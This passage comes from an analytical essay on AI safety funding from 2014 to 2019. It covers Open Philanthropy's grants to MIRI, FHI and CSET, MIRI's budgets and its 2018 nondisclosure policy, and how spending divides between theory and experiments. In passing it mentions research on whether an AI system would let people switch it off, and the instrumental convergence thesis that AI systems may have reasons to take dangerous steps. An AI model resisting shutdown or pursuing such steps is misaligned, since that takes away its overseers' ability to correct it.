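Counted by award date, the mix of research types changes from year to year, with no clearly theoretical grant in 2018 and no clearly empirical one in 2019. Spreading each grant over the years it covers gives a steadier mix, because MIRI was still using its 2017 grant in 2018, and the Stanford and Berkeley groups were still using theirs in 2019. The spread figures also grow continuously, whereas awards fell by two thirds in 2018. Nearly half of the money outside OpenAI was for work after 2019, so a total of awards greatly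 overstates what these grants paid for during the period.

Spreading a grant evenly over time overstates early spending by a new organisation that still has to hire people. This method assigns CHAI $0.46 million of spending in the last five months of 2016, but Farquhar thought the centre spent about $0.05 million. Using his figure, the empirical share for that year would be at most 19%. Open Philanthropy gave only a 50% chance that, two years on, CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one of its advisers.

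### The 2016 review of MIRI's research

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge, so before the first grant it organised a review of five recent results, all from the agent foundations programme. MIRI chose the results and, at Open Philanthropy's request, favoured work by newer staff. Four were about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and the fifth was about reflective reasoning, in which a system has to reason reliably about computations like its own.

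Two of four technical advisers (Amodei, Christiano, Steinhardt and Christopher Olah) reviewed each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. The funder's staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss what they had found.

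Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on agent foundations and, more tentatively, that the programme had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research the funder might support. Some advisers thought versions of this research could be quite valuable if pursued well, but the advisers strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Reviewers mostly found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on reflective reasoning in proof software. Its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work.

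The advisers also tried to judge the combined output of five selected MIRI results, mainly by newer staff. According to the funder's summary, it was about what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working without supervision for one to three years. Older papers were less suitable for this review, partly because Christiano, one of the reviewers, had collaborated with MIRI on some of them.

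Before the review, MIRI predicted that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not its research had made real progress. If that is right, the poor reviews are weak evidence against the research, because good and bad work would have received similar reviews. MIRI made the prediction beforehand, so it was not simply an excuse for a bad result. But it also left Open Philanthropy with no practical way to judge the research. Open Philanthropy had already talked at length with MIRI and other safety researchers, and saw no compelling alternative to expert review.

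The choice of advisers might also have affected the verdict on MIRI. Amodei and Christiano were at OpenAI when it received its grant, and Steinhardt received a grant in 2019, so three of the four advisers later benefited from Open Philanthropy's support for other approaches. This doesn't show that they were unfair to MIRI, and Christiano, who had thought about these problems the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of them about its work.

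Because of its doubts, Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It settled on $500,000 for one year, although it thought one could make a case for anything between nothing and $1.5 million. Its reasons for giving anything included:

- It might have misjudged the research, and MIRI's work was less likely than most to attract other funding.
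- MIRI was unusually pessimistic about making AI safe, and it was useful to have some people looking for ways that standard approaches could fail.
- MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values in depth as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention.
- Its new machine-learning agenda might turn out better, though its staff had very little hands-on experience of machine learning.

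The size of the grant is a poor measure of how highly Open Philanthropy rated agent foundations, because part of the money was meant to recognize past work and some to compensate for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review.

### Why the support grew

The fifth result in the review was logical induction, a method that treats probabilities as market prices. In 2016 it was still unpublished and MIRI wanted it kept confidential, so no outside expert reviewed it. Only Dewey and Christiano wrote assessments, after seeing a presentation. MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its older work.

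By October 2017 Open Philanthropy had a very positive review of logical induction from an unnamed outside researcher who had an outstanding reputation in machine learning and was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was comparably excited about MIRI's research. It now gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate.

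One enthusiastic reviewer is limited evidence, especially if the funder had asked several people before finding one. Open Philanthropy said that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research. But it saw a much more robust case than before that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It was also less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had by then funded several other groups. It made the larger grant even though it still expected most other approaches to be more useful than this unusual one.

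In 2016 Open Philanthropy said it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for MIRI two or three years later without a stronger case for the research. It made the February 2019 award without a new review of the research. It saw the arguments much as before, and a committee that advised it on effective altruism organisations set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The award was in addition to the 2017 grant. If each grant is spread evenly over its term, the two gave MIRI about $2.5 million in 2019, or 38% of that year's technical research funding outside OpenAI.

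## MIRI's budget and its 2018 nondisclosure policy

Open Philanthropy's grants covered less than half of MIRI's 2019 spending. The rest of the budget also matters because MIRI received most of the money that clearly paid for theory, and any error in classifying its work changes the totals for the whole field.

### The budget

The table gives MIRI's budget in millions of dollars. MIRI's annual reviews for 2014 to 2016 report what it raised but not what it spent, so the spending figures for those years are Farquhar's. The later figures are MIRI's own.

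| Year | Early forecast | Spending | Contributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | – | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| 2015 | – | 1.65 | 1.58 |
| 2016 | 1.83 | 1.75–1.84 | 2.29 |
| 2017 | 2.0–2.2 | 2.1 | 5.85 |
| 2018 | 2.8 | 3.75 | 5.1 |
| 2019 | 3.5 | about 6 | – |

The first three contribution totals come from MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), *2015 in review* (2016) and *2016 in review* (2017). *2017 in review* (2018) and *2018 in review* (2019) give MIRI's spending and contributions for 2017 and 2018. In its fundraiser post at the end of 2019, MIRI (2019) put that year's spending at around $6 million.

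A tax filing supports the 2018 figure. Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes American non-profits' filings, lists expenses of $3,660,550, about $90,000 less than MIRI's own total. MIRI had warned of small differences like this, partly because its formal accounts spread the cost of renovating an office over several years.

Farquhar has two lines for MIRI in 2016, $1.75m for its general budget and $0.09m from FLI. He may have been right to add them, without counting the FLI grant twice, because their sum of $1.84m is very close to the budget of $1,825,000 a year that MIRI (2015) was planning for. MIRI expected about $100,000 of its 2016 budget to come from FLI.

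MIRI's spending forecasts were much too low from 2018 onwards. MIRI (2017) expected to spend $3.5m in 2019. A year later, MIRI (2018) raised this forecast to $4.8m, with a range of $4.4m to $5.5m. Actual spending was above the top of that range, and the $4.8m forecast was about a fifth too low.

Much of this growth had little to do with anyone's view of theory. At the start of 2016, MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016) estimated that the institute would need close to $2m a year by mid-2017 to support about ten researchers. MIRI raised nearly three times as much in 2017, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency donated during a steep rise in prices. One anonymous donor gave $1.01m in ether, and Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave $764,970. Without the cryptocurrency, MIRI would still have raised about $3.4m, one and a half times its 2016 total.

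### A falling share

In the figures Farquhar published through CEA, MIRI was the only non-profit doing technical research, so his non-profit line is MIRI's share. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| All other technical work | 0.00 | 0.70 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| MIRI's share of technical spending | 100% | 70% | 39% | 37% |
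| MIRI's share of all safety spending | 54% | 50% | 28% | 23% |

MIRI's budget more than doubled over these years, but its share of technical spending fell by almost two thirds. The share fell because other organizations' spending grew faster, not because anyone moved money from agent foundations to machine learning. MIRI's annual budget rose by $1.13m, while annual spending by companies and universities rose from zero to $3.58m.

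MIRI's share of technical spending may have stopped falling after 2017. Its spending nearly tripled between 2017 and 2019, so the rest of the technical field would have had to spend about $10.2m in 2019 to keep MIRI's share at 37%. Open Philanthropy's other technical grants, excluding OpenAI, come to only about $4m for that year when spread over their terms. Most of the remaining $6m or so would have had to come from companies, whose 2019 spending nobody seems to have estimated.

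### What the money bought

From 2014 to 2016, MIRI spent most of its budget on agent foundations research. In 2014 it released 14 technical papers and reports, but also 54 interviews with experts and a fair amount of strategy research, so not all of its budget went to technical work.

The work that led to logical induction is an example of how this research proceeded. MIRI wanted a reasoner's probabilities for unproved statements to respect known logical relationships and to reflect patterns, such as how often each digit turns up in π. In 2015 MIRI had a separate algorithm for each requirement, and the two approaches seemed incompatible. The following year Scott Garrabrant found that a single algorithm could meet both requirements.

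MIRI announced its machine-learning agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", in 2016. Jessica Taylor led it, with help from a new assistant researcher, and MIRI ran three workshops on it that year. The agenda focused on making systems tolerate their designers' errors and on specifying what people value. MIRI reported less progress than it had expected in both areas, partly because the work was still preliminary. In 2017 it cut back work on the agenda, which it had found less obviously tractable than its other research, and the people working on it left for other projects. Their departure was the main reason MIRI spent less than it had planned that year.

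A reviewer who compared safety charities for donors every year at first thought MIRI's move towards machine learning was a mistake. By the end of 2017, the reviewer had decided that the change was smaller than it had sounded, because most of MIRI's published work was still agent foundations. This is a good reason to keep coding MIRI's 2016 budget as theory, although published work is a less reliable guide for 2017.

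The larger change began in 2017, when MIRI started new research directions that involved a lot of programming. MIRI's *2018 Update*, by its director, Nate Soares, and other staff, describes them only in general terms. The most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. MIRI wanted a method that would be as widely applicable but produce systems people could understand and direct. It wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and used the software to test its intuitions.

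MIRI could hire for this work more easily than for agent foundations, which needed an unusual kind of mathematician. It set out to add about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, and by December 2019 it had added eight.

The extra spending in 2018 included some non-research costs, such as about $300,000 to secure and renovate an office, about $170,000 for interns, and eight workshops that introduced programmers to AI risk. MIRI also gave raises to staff it had been paying well below market rates. Farquhar warned that high salaries could inflate the apparent growth of safety work at companies, and this also applies to MIRI from 2018, though to a lesser degree.

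### The nondisclosure policy

In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit.

MIRI worried that some of its discoveries might help people build more powerful AI, and thought it would be hard to tell in advance which ones. Soares illustrates this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations safer but not faster, and publishing it could hardly speed up AI. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. If alignment research turned out to be more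 like probability theory, publishing it could do harm many years later.

Soares also argued that this worry was slowing the research, because researchers who expected to publish were avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, often without quite noticing. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. The new policy let them explore an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to release.

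The remaining reasons had more to do with time. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders is slow, and MIRI thought few people would benefit. Soares compared its work at the time to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could not put it into equations. Most physicists could reasonably have skipped the notebooks and waited for James Clerk Maxwell to write the equations.

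MIRI admitted that the policy would make it harder to recruit, get useful criticism from outside, help other researchers and raise money. It said it had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks, and that the policy had become workable partly because money was less scarce. The cryptocurrency donations therefore probably helped make the secrecy possible, as well as paying for the new staff.

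Publications became a poor measure of MIRI's research nearly two years before it announced its nondisclosure policy in 2018. MIRI had been withholding a growing part of its results since early 2017. It had also decided that writing up so much work was one of its main mistakes of 2016, and planned to spend less time on papers in 2017.

### Paying for unseen work

The reviewer who had doubted the machine-learning agenda found the new policy very awkward. If some safety research really is dangerous to publish, donors who insist on seeing it are paying people to reveal things they should keep secret. But donors cannot tell whether an institute that shows them no research is doing valuable secret work, has failed to produce anything, or has staff who simply enjoy feeling that they have important secrets.

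The reviewer suggested, as one remedy, that large donors read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else. There was no public sign that MIRI had arranged this. It might not have worked well anyway, since Open Philanthropy had struggled to judge MIRI's research in 2016 even when it could read the papers. Open Philanthropy made a bigger grant in 2017 largely because of an outside review of logical induction, a review that would have been harder to get if MIRI had kept that result private.

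In the month it announced its nondisclosure policy, MIRI was forecasting a budget of $4.8m for the next year, but the reviewer found that it had published almost nothing in 2018.

MIRI published essentially no finished papers in 2018. It lists about 30 write-ups for the year, nearly all of them forum posts. Interns or associates based elsewhere wrote some of them. The most substantial is "Embedded Agency", which introduces the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI described the year's public results as interesting but not groundbreaking, and said they were not a good guide to its overall progress.

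In 2014 MIRI's budget came to about $68,000 for each technical paper or report. In 2018 it came to about $125,000 for each write-up, or well over $1m for each finished paper. MIRI was withholding most of its output in 2018, so neither figure for that year is a sensible measure of its productivity.

MIRI scored its own progress on agent foundations on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). The scores for 2017 and 2018 cover only public work.

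| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision theory: how an agent should choose | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models: how it can model a world larger than itself | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Robust delegation: how it can trust a successor | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Between 2016 and 2018 the scores fell in all three areas while spending doubled. Secrecy explains some of the decline, since more of the 2018 research was private than Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, had expected when he made his predictions for the year. The shift of effort to the new directions probably explains some of it too, and agent foundations may also have had a bad year, but an outsider can't tell how much each contributed.

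### The effect on the empirical share

Undisclosed work still needs a category in a count of theory and experiments, so the next table codes MIRI's spending in three ways: all theory, half theory and half mixed, and all mixed.

The 2017 row uses Farquhar's forecast, with company spending counted as empirical, CHAI as mixed, and the university projects divided in the same proportions as their FLI awards. There is no such list for 2019, so the 2019 rows combine MIRI's $6m with Open Philanthropy's other technical grants, excluding those to OpenAI and spread over their terms ($1.13m empirical and $2.82m mixed). Each 2019 row also adds one of three figures for company spending, all of it counted as empirical. The lowest figure, $2.1m, assumes no growth since Farquhar's 2017 forecast, and the other two are guesses.

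| Year and company spending | MIRI all theoretical | Half of MIRI mixed | All of MIRI mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017, $2.1m | 40–58% | 40–77% | 40–95% |
| 2019, $2.1m | 27–50% | 27–75% | 27–100% |
| 2019, $5m | 41–60% | 41–80% | 41–100% |
| 2019, $10m | 56–70% | 56–85% | 56–100% |

The low bound is constant along each row, but the high bound varies widely. It reaches 100% in the 2019 rows because MIRI's money is the only clearly theoretical funding in the calculation, and coding all of it as mixed leaves none. The 100% figure results from gaps in the records, which omit FLI's 2018 grants and other university funding, and is not a realistic estimate.

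Coding all of MIRI's work as mixed also overstates the amount of experimental work. Agent foundations remained a priority in 2018, and an unpublished proof is still theory. Only the classification of the new directions is uncertain. MIRI described some of them as experiments, and a coder who saw the software might well call parts of it empirical.

Even so, most of it is probably better coded as theory, because MIRI was mainly looking for a replacement for existing machine-learning methods rather than experimenting with them. MIRI also conceded that its results were supported mostly by abstract arguments and only weakly by working demonstrations. Soares told readers that if logical induction didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. The first column is therefore the most accurate, though the high bound should perhaps be some way towards the second.

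Whether experiments or theory received more funding in 2019 depends more on company spending than on MIRI's undisclosed research. With MIRI's work counted as theory, experiments are ahead at both bounds only if the companies spent more than about $7.7m on safety. If they spent $2.1m, theory is level with experiments at the high bound and well ahead at the low bound.

### What became of the research

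At the end of 2019 Soares reported that progress on the new directions had been steady but slower than expected. He was disappointed by how much time had gone into clearing up his own confusions, but still expected exciting results reasonably soon.

A year later he wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because he thought the work was moving too slowly to be ready before very advanced AI arrived. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved on to new experiments. MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its ambitions for alignment research in 2021 and 2022.

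This outcome doesn't affect how the money should be coded, because the research counts as theory whether or not it succeeded, but it does bear on the donors' problem. MIRI spent about $12m from 2017 to 2019, and the new directions were its largest focus for much of that time, yet outsiders learned that they were in trouble mainly because MIRI chose to say so. The announcement left out the technical details other researchers would need to judge what had gone wrong. Most of MIRI's other research in those years was also private, and MIRI cautioned that the part it published was unrepresentative of the whole.

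## Spending on strategy, policy and forecasting

Most of FHI's 2014 budget went to strategy research, which addresses questions that can't be settled by proving theorems or training networks. Strategy research accounted for 46% of AI safety spending that year and about a quarter in 2016, and it received much larger grants in 2018 and 2019. Counting this money as theory, rather than excluding it, makes the field look far more theoretical.

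### What the work was

FHI's central subject was macrostrategy. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes much of this work as a search for "crucial considerations", facts or arguments that radically change which actions look best for humanity's long-term future.

Some of this work was about AI. In 2016 Bostrom finished a paper on how openness in AI development might affect the long-run outcome. With Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, he also published a mathematical model of teams racing to build advanced AI, in which a winner-takes-all prize can push the teams to put speed ahead of caution.

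In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to set up a programme on AI governance. FHI had come to think that a technical solution might not be enough, because getting people to develop and use AI safely raised separate problems. The programme produced a research agenda, and in 2018 Jeffrey Ding published a long report on China's AI capabilities.

AI Impacts, a very small organization, worked on forecasting, for example by estimating when hardware as powerful as a human brain would cost no more than a human worker. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) announced $8,700 from FHI and $49,310 from FLI, together enough for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Katja Grace also led a 2017 survey in which AI experts expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave some probability to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

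The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group run by Seth Baum, modelled several kinds of disaster. In one AI project, Baum and colleagues split a disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel into three statements and expressed each thinker's views as probabilities. They then assigned a probability to each thinker being right. One reader suspected that this last step only reproduced the modellers' own opinion.

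Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* explains why a funder might pay for research like this before funding advocacy for particular policies. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or it might help countries with lower safety standards get ahead. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. On average it produces 40 units, at $25,000 each. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. Research that shows which goals are harmful could therefore be worth a lot, although it is hard to tell in advance whether it will be.

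### A falling share

Farquhar's estimates of strategy spending, in millions of dollars, are almost entirely for FHI. The first row includes the Oxford-Cambridge strategy centre that FLI funded in 2015.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FHI and the strategy centre | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| All other strategy projects | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| **All strategy** | **0.80** | **0.93** | **1.50** | **2.14** |
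| Share of all safety spending | 46% | 28% | 23% | 24% |

Strategy spending nearly doubled between 2014 and 2016, but technical spending grew almost fivefold. In the post CEA published, Farquhar worried that non-technical funding had not kept up with the field. He thought this was probably because there was no clear way to train people for such work, and suggested a master's or PhD programme. He expected gaps in long-run guidance for policymakers and in communication between safety researchers and the rest of the AI community.

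A reader's comment under the post supports his explanation. The reader asked whether strategy had anything like "Concrete Problems", since a newcomer would not know what the research was, what skills it needed or which problems to start on. The reply was that such a paper might not exist. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey also thought that effective altruists had historically put less emphasis on strategic risks, the risks from how governments and other powerful actors respond to advanced AI.

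But Farquhar himself forecast that spending on strategy would grow by 43% in 2017 and spending on technical work by 21%, so by his figures strategy's share had roughly stopped falling by the time he raised the concern.

The strategy figures are probably too high, because Farquhar seems to have counted most of the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI's) budget as AI strategy. In early 2017 Open Philanthropy put FHI's expenses at around £1 million a year, or $1.23 million at the exchange rate for its grant. Farquhar's strategy figure for 2016 is $1.20 million, though some of that would have gone to Cambridge. FHI's review of 2016 listed AI strategy as one of four core areas, alongside macrostrategy, technical AI safety and biotechnology safety. Its staff also wrote about extraterrestrial life and medical ethics. According to Sandberg, the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million between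 2013 and 2016 to study systemic risk in the insurance industry.

### The grants to FHI and CSET

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended awards to FHI of up to £13,428,434 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*. People sometimes quote this as $13.4 million, but the figure is in pounds. At $1.30 to the pound it would be about $17.5 million. (Good Ventures gives a maximum £100,000 lower.)

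The Future of Humanity Institute announced that £6 million of its Open Philanthropy grant was committed up front and that the rest depended on hiring. By January 2021 Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810. Sandberg says that much of the grant stayed unspent because Oxford's philosophy faculty had little capacity to handle hiring and later froze it.

The grant paid for much more than AI strategy. Its largest parts were for a training programme for young researchers, biosecurity, and the AI governance programme. FHI planned to spend some of it on technical AI safety and on scholarships for up to eight graduate students. Neither FHI nor Open Philanthropy published a breakdown, so the whole amount is an upper limit on what went to AI strategy.

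The other grant was much larger, at $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy recommended it in January 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. The founding team included a data scientist, a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and a former military appeals judge.

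Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* explains the reasoning behind the CSET grant. The funder thought that national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could make an arms race more likely. It wanted them to have better advice before demands for government action became frequent. It also worried that the grant might be premature, or that CSET might draw attention to AI and prompt harmful early regulation.

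The next table spreads both grants evenly over their terms, in millions of dollars. It uses the committed amount for FHI.

| | Awarded | 2018 | 2019 | After 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FHI | 12.25 | 2.04 | 4.08 | 6.13 |
| CSET | 55.00 | 0.00 | 11.00 | 44.00 |
| **Both** | **67.25** | **2.04** | **15.08** | **50.13** |

Counted in full when awarded, these two grants total about two and a half times Open Philanthropy's $26.4 million for technical research outside OpenAI. Spread over the years they cover, they come to $17.1 million by the end of 2019, compared with $13.8 million for the technical grants. The $17.1 million probably overstates what the two organizations had spent, because CSET was still hiring towards an eventual full-time staff of more than 50. If FHI had used only the £6 million it received up front, its 2019 figure would be about $2.6 million.

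One can check whether the decline in strategy's share reversed by comparing the 2019 figures with MIRI's $6 million, Open Philanthropy's other technical grants and the three earlier guesses for company spending. The middle column assumes CSET spent half its yearly allowance in 2019.

| Company safety spending | Strategy share with FHI alone | With FHI and half of CSET | With FHI and all of CSET |
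| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.1m | 25% | 44% | 56% |
| $5m | 21% | 39% | 50% |
| $10m | 17% | 32% | 43% |

Strategy's share in 2019 was well above its 2016 level, and perhaps back to its 2014 level, if the CSET grant is included. Without that grant, the share was about the same as in 2016 or a little lower. The reversal therefore depends on a single grant, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it belongs in the total.

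CSET's money counts as AI safety funding because of the funder's motive. But Muehlhauser says Open Philanthropy funds governance work it expects to help, whether or not the people doing it are interested in transformative AI. Many of CSET's reports would probably fail Riedel and Deibel's test for papers. CSET therefore belongs in a count of what donors worried about AI safety funded, though most of its work would be left out of a count of research by people who shared that worry.

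### Counting strategy as theory

Strategy research involves no experiments on learning systems, so it is easy to group it with agent foundations as "theory", but doing so makes a large difference to the figures for theory.

Counting FHI's strategy budget as theory would nearly double apparent spending on theory in 2014, from MIRI's $0.95 million to $1.75 million. The empirical share is zero either way.

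For 2016, whether theory clearly received more money than experiments depends on whether strategy spending counts as theory. With the FLI projects coded by research type, technical spending divides into about $2.18 million for theory, $1.85 million for experiments and $0.64 million for mixed work. Theory leads by less than a fifth, and the mixed work could easily reverse that lead. Adding the $1.50 million for strategy raises theory to $3.68 million, about twice the figure for experiments, which keeps it ahead even if all the mixed work was empirical.

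The same calculation for the other years gives these empirical shares:

| Year | Technical work only | Strategy counted as theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 0% | 0% |
| 2015 | 30% | 21% |
| 2016 | 40–53% | 30–40% |
| 2016, with both DeepMind corrections | 24–40% | 18–29% |
| 2017 (forecast) | 40–58% | 29–42% |
| 2019, companies spent $5m | 41–60% | 20–30% |
| 2019, companies spent $10m | 56–70% | 32–40% |

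In the last row, experiments received more money than theory at both bounds when only technical work is counted, but less at both when strategy is counted as theory. Nearly three quarters of that strategy money went to CSET, where it paid former intelligence officials to advise Congress and the Pentagon. It therefore seems wrong to conclude from this change that the field had turned to abstract theory.

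The comparison should include only technical work, because the dispute is about proofs and experiments as ways of making AI safe. Ding's report on China and experiments on networks could not have replaced each other. Much strategy research, including Grace's survey, is also empirical in the everyday sense. The model of racing teams is as mathematical as some of MIRI's papers, but it describes the choices of the people building AI, not how to design a safe system.

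In 2016, 28% to 38% of all AI safety funding went to experiments. The rest included funding for strategy, ethics and outreach, so not all of it went to theory.

### FHI's conceptual work on AI

FHI should not be left out entirely, because some of its research was technical by any definition. It hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong co-wrote the 2015 paper on whether an AI system would let people switch it off, and "Safely Interruptible Agents". It would be inconsistent to call that research theory when MIRI paid for it and strategy when FHI did.

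Some work with no mathematics in it arguably counts as theoretical too. FHI researchers developed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that very different goals would give such systems reasons to take the same dangerous steps. Much of agent foundations assumes both theses. They are conceptual arguments about AI systems, so a coder who applied the definition of theoretical work literally would include them.

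FHI's own headings are not enough to classify its work by research type. Its 2016 review lists "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper written with Nate Soares of MIRI, under macrostrategy, but the same paper would count as agent foundations at MIRI.

Technical work was a small part of what FHI did. Open Philanthropy described FHI's focus as strategic analysis and thought its technical proficiency in machine learning was "somewhat limited". Much of FHI's conceptual writing argued that advanced AI could be dangerous, which is more a reason to do technical research than an example of it.

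FHI's technical work also went beyond theory. In 2016 Owain Evans led two papers on reinforcement learning, one about people supervising an agent as it learns and the other about agents whose score drops each time they observe their reward. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) was conceptual, but it argued that many uses of very capable AI would not need an agent with goals, so it would be wrong to count it towards a supposed excess of theory about ideal agents.

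The best solution is to code FHI's technical papers in the same way as other organisations' papers and treat the rest of its work as strategy. Dividing its spending this way requires a guess, since FHI did not publish figures by area. If it spent equally on its four areas in 2016, technical safety received about $0.30 million. Treating that as mixed work changes the empirical share for the year from 40–53% to 37–56%, and treating it all as theory changes it to 37–50%. Theory would exceed empirical work at both bounds only if FHI had spent a little more than a quarter of its budget on technical theory. That share may be right for 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, but it seems too high for 2016, when Evans was working on machine learning and the new strategy centre was growing.

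## Counts of researchers

At the end of 2016, about a dozen full-time researchers worked on technical AI safety at MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. This figure is based on Farquhar's post, published by CEA, which gave some headcounts alongside budgets. MIRI had seven research fellows, and DeepMind had three to four full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one full-time worker or the same amount of part-time work. Farquhar wrote that "OpenAI and GoogleBrain probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs", which could mean each of them or both together.

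He seems to have meant the range to apply to each company, since his spreadsheet budgets for 1.5 researchers at OpenAI and 0.5 at Google Brain, the two ends of that range. Using the midpoint of the DeepMind range gives about 5.5 FTEs at the companies and 12.5 in total.

Farquhar gave no headcount for the universities, where FLI's grantees spent about $1.16m that year. Open Philanthropy thought one graduate student would cost more than $60,000 a year. At a guess of $80,000 per student, the money would have paid for about 14.6 FTEs. At $60,000 it would have paid for 19, and at $100,000 for 12. The universities may therefore have had more research time than MIRI and the companies together, spread over 20 projects.

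### Research types by people and by money

The next table codes these people by research type and compares the empirical share of people with that of money. Every row except the last covers only MIRI and the companies. The last also includes the university projects, divided in the same proportions as their FLI awards. The money column uses MIRI's general budget of $1.75m.

| Assumption | Theoretical FTEs | Empirical FTEs | Mixed FTEs | Empirical share of people | Empirical share of money |
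| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All company researchers empirical | 7.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 44% | 48% |
| Orseau theoretical | 8.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 36% | 39% |
| Orseau theoretical, Christiano mixed | 8.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 28–36% | 30–39% |
| Orseau theoretical, three DeepMind hires worked two months | 8.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 24% | 27% |
| All company researchers empirical, plus universities | 11.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 30–59% | 40–54% |

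At MIRI and the companies, the two measures differ by only a few percentage points, and theory is ahead on both. That lead is uncertain, though. If DeepMind had four researchers and the other two companies had three between them, the companies would have matched MIRI's seven. If DeepMind had three and the others only half of one, the empirical share would fall to 33%.

Universities matter more when counting researchers than when counting money, because students cost less to fund. In the last row, universities account for about a quarter of the money but more than half of the people. Most university work either mixes theory with experiments or is hard to classify from an abstract, so the range is wider for people than for money, and either theory or experiments could have had more researchers.

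The coding of MIRI's staff is also open to dispute. According to Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), about half of MIRI's research since 2016 was on its machine-learning agenda. Coding half of the fellows as mixed would raise the top of the range for MIRI and the companies from 44% to 72%. But MIRI's own reviews describe a smaller effort, and coding only Taylor, who led the agenda, as mixed gives a range of 44–52%.

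Farquhar's headcount also leaves out FHI's technical researchers. Adding Armstrong as a full-time theorist and Evans as a full-time mixed researcher changes the 44% figure to 38–45%.

### How salaries separate the two measures

Suppose that companies spend $3m on safety experiments and MIRI spends $3m on theory. The companies can employ ten researchers at $300,000 each, and MIRI can employ twelve at its 2016 cost of $250,000 per research fellow. Experiments receive 50% of the money but account for only 10 of the 22 researchers, or 45%. If a company researcher costs $600,000, the companies can employ five, and the share of researchers working on experiments falls to 29%.

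If one of the twelve MIRI fellows takes a company job and MIRI's budget falls by $250,000, measured spending rises from $6m to $6.05m, because the company job adds $300,000. There are still 22 researchers. If MIRI's budget stays the same, perhaps because it still has to pay for its office and support staff, measured spending rises by the full $300,000.

The effect is much bigger for someone with very little funding. If a researcher who costs a non-profit $30,000 a year moves to a $300,000 job, measured spending rises by $270,000 a year, but the number of researchers in the field stays the same. If that person was already running experiments, the empirical share of spending rises even though nobody has changed what they work on.

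A headcount is therefore the better measure of how the field used its scarce researchers. But it misses part of what people put into experiments, because some of the extra cost at a company is not salary. Farquhar's $300,000 includes computing, which experiments need and proofs mostly don't.

### Estimates for 2017 to 2019

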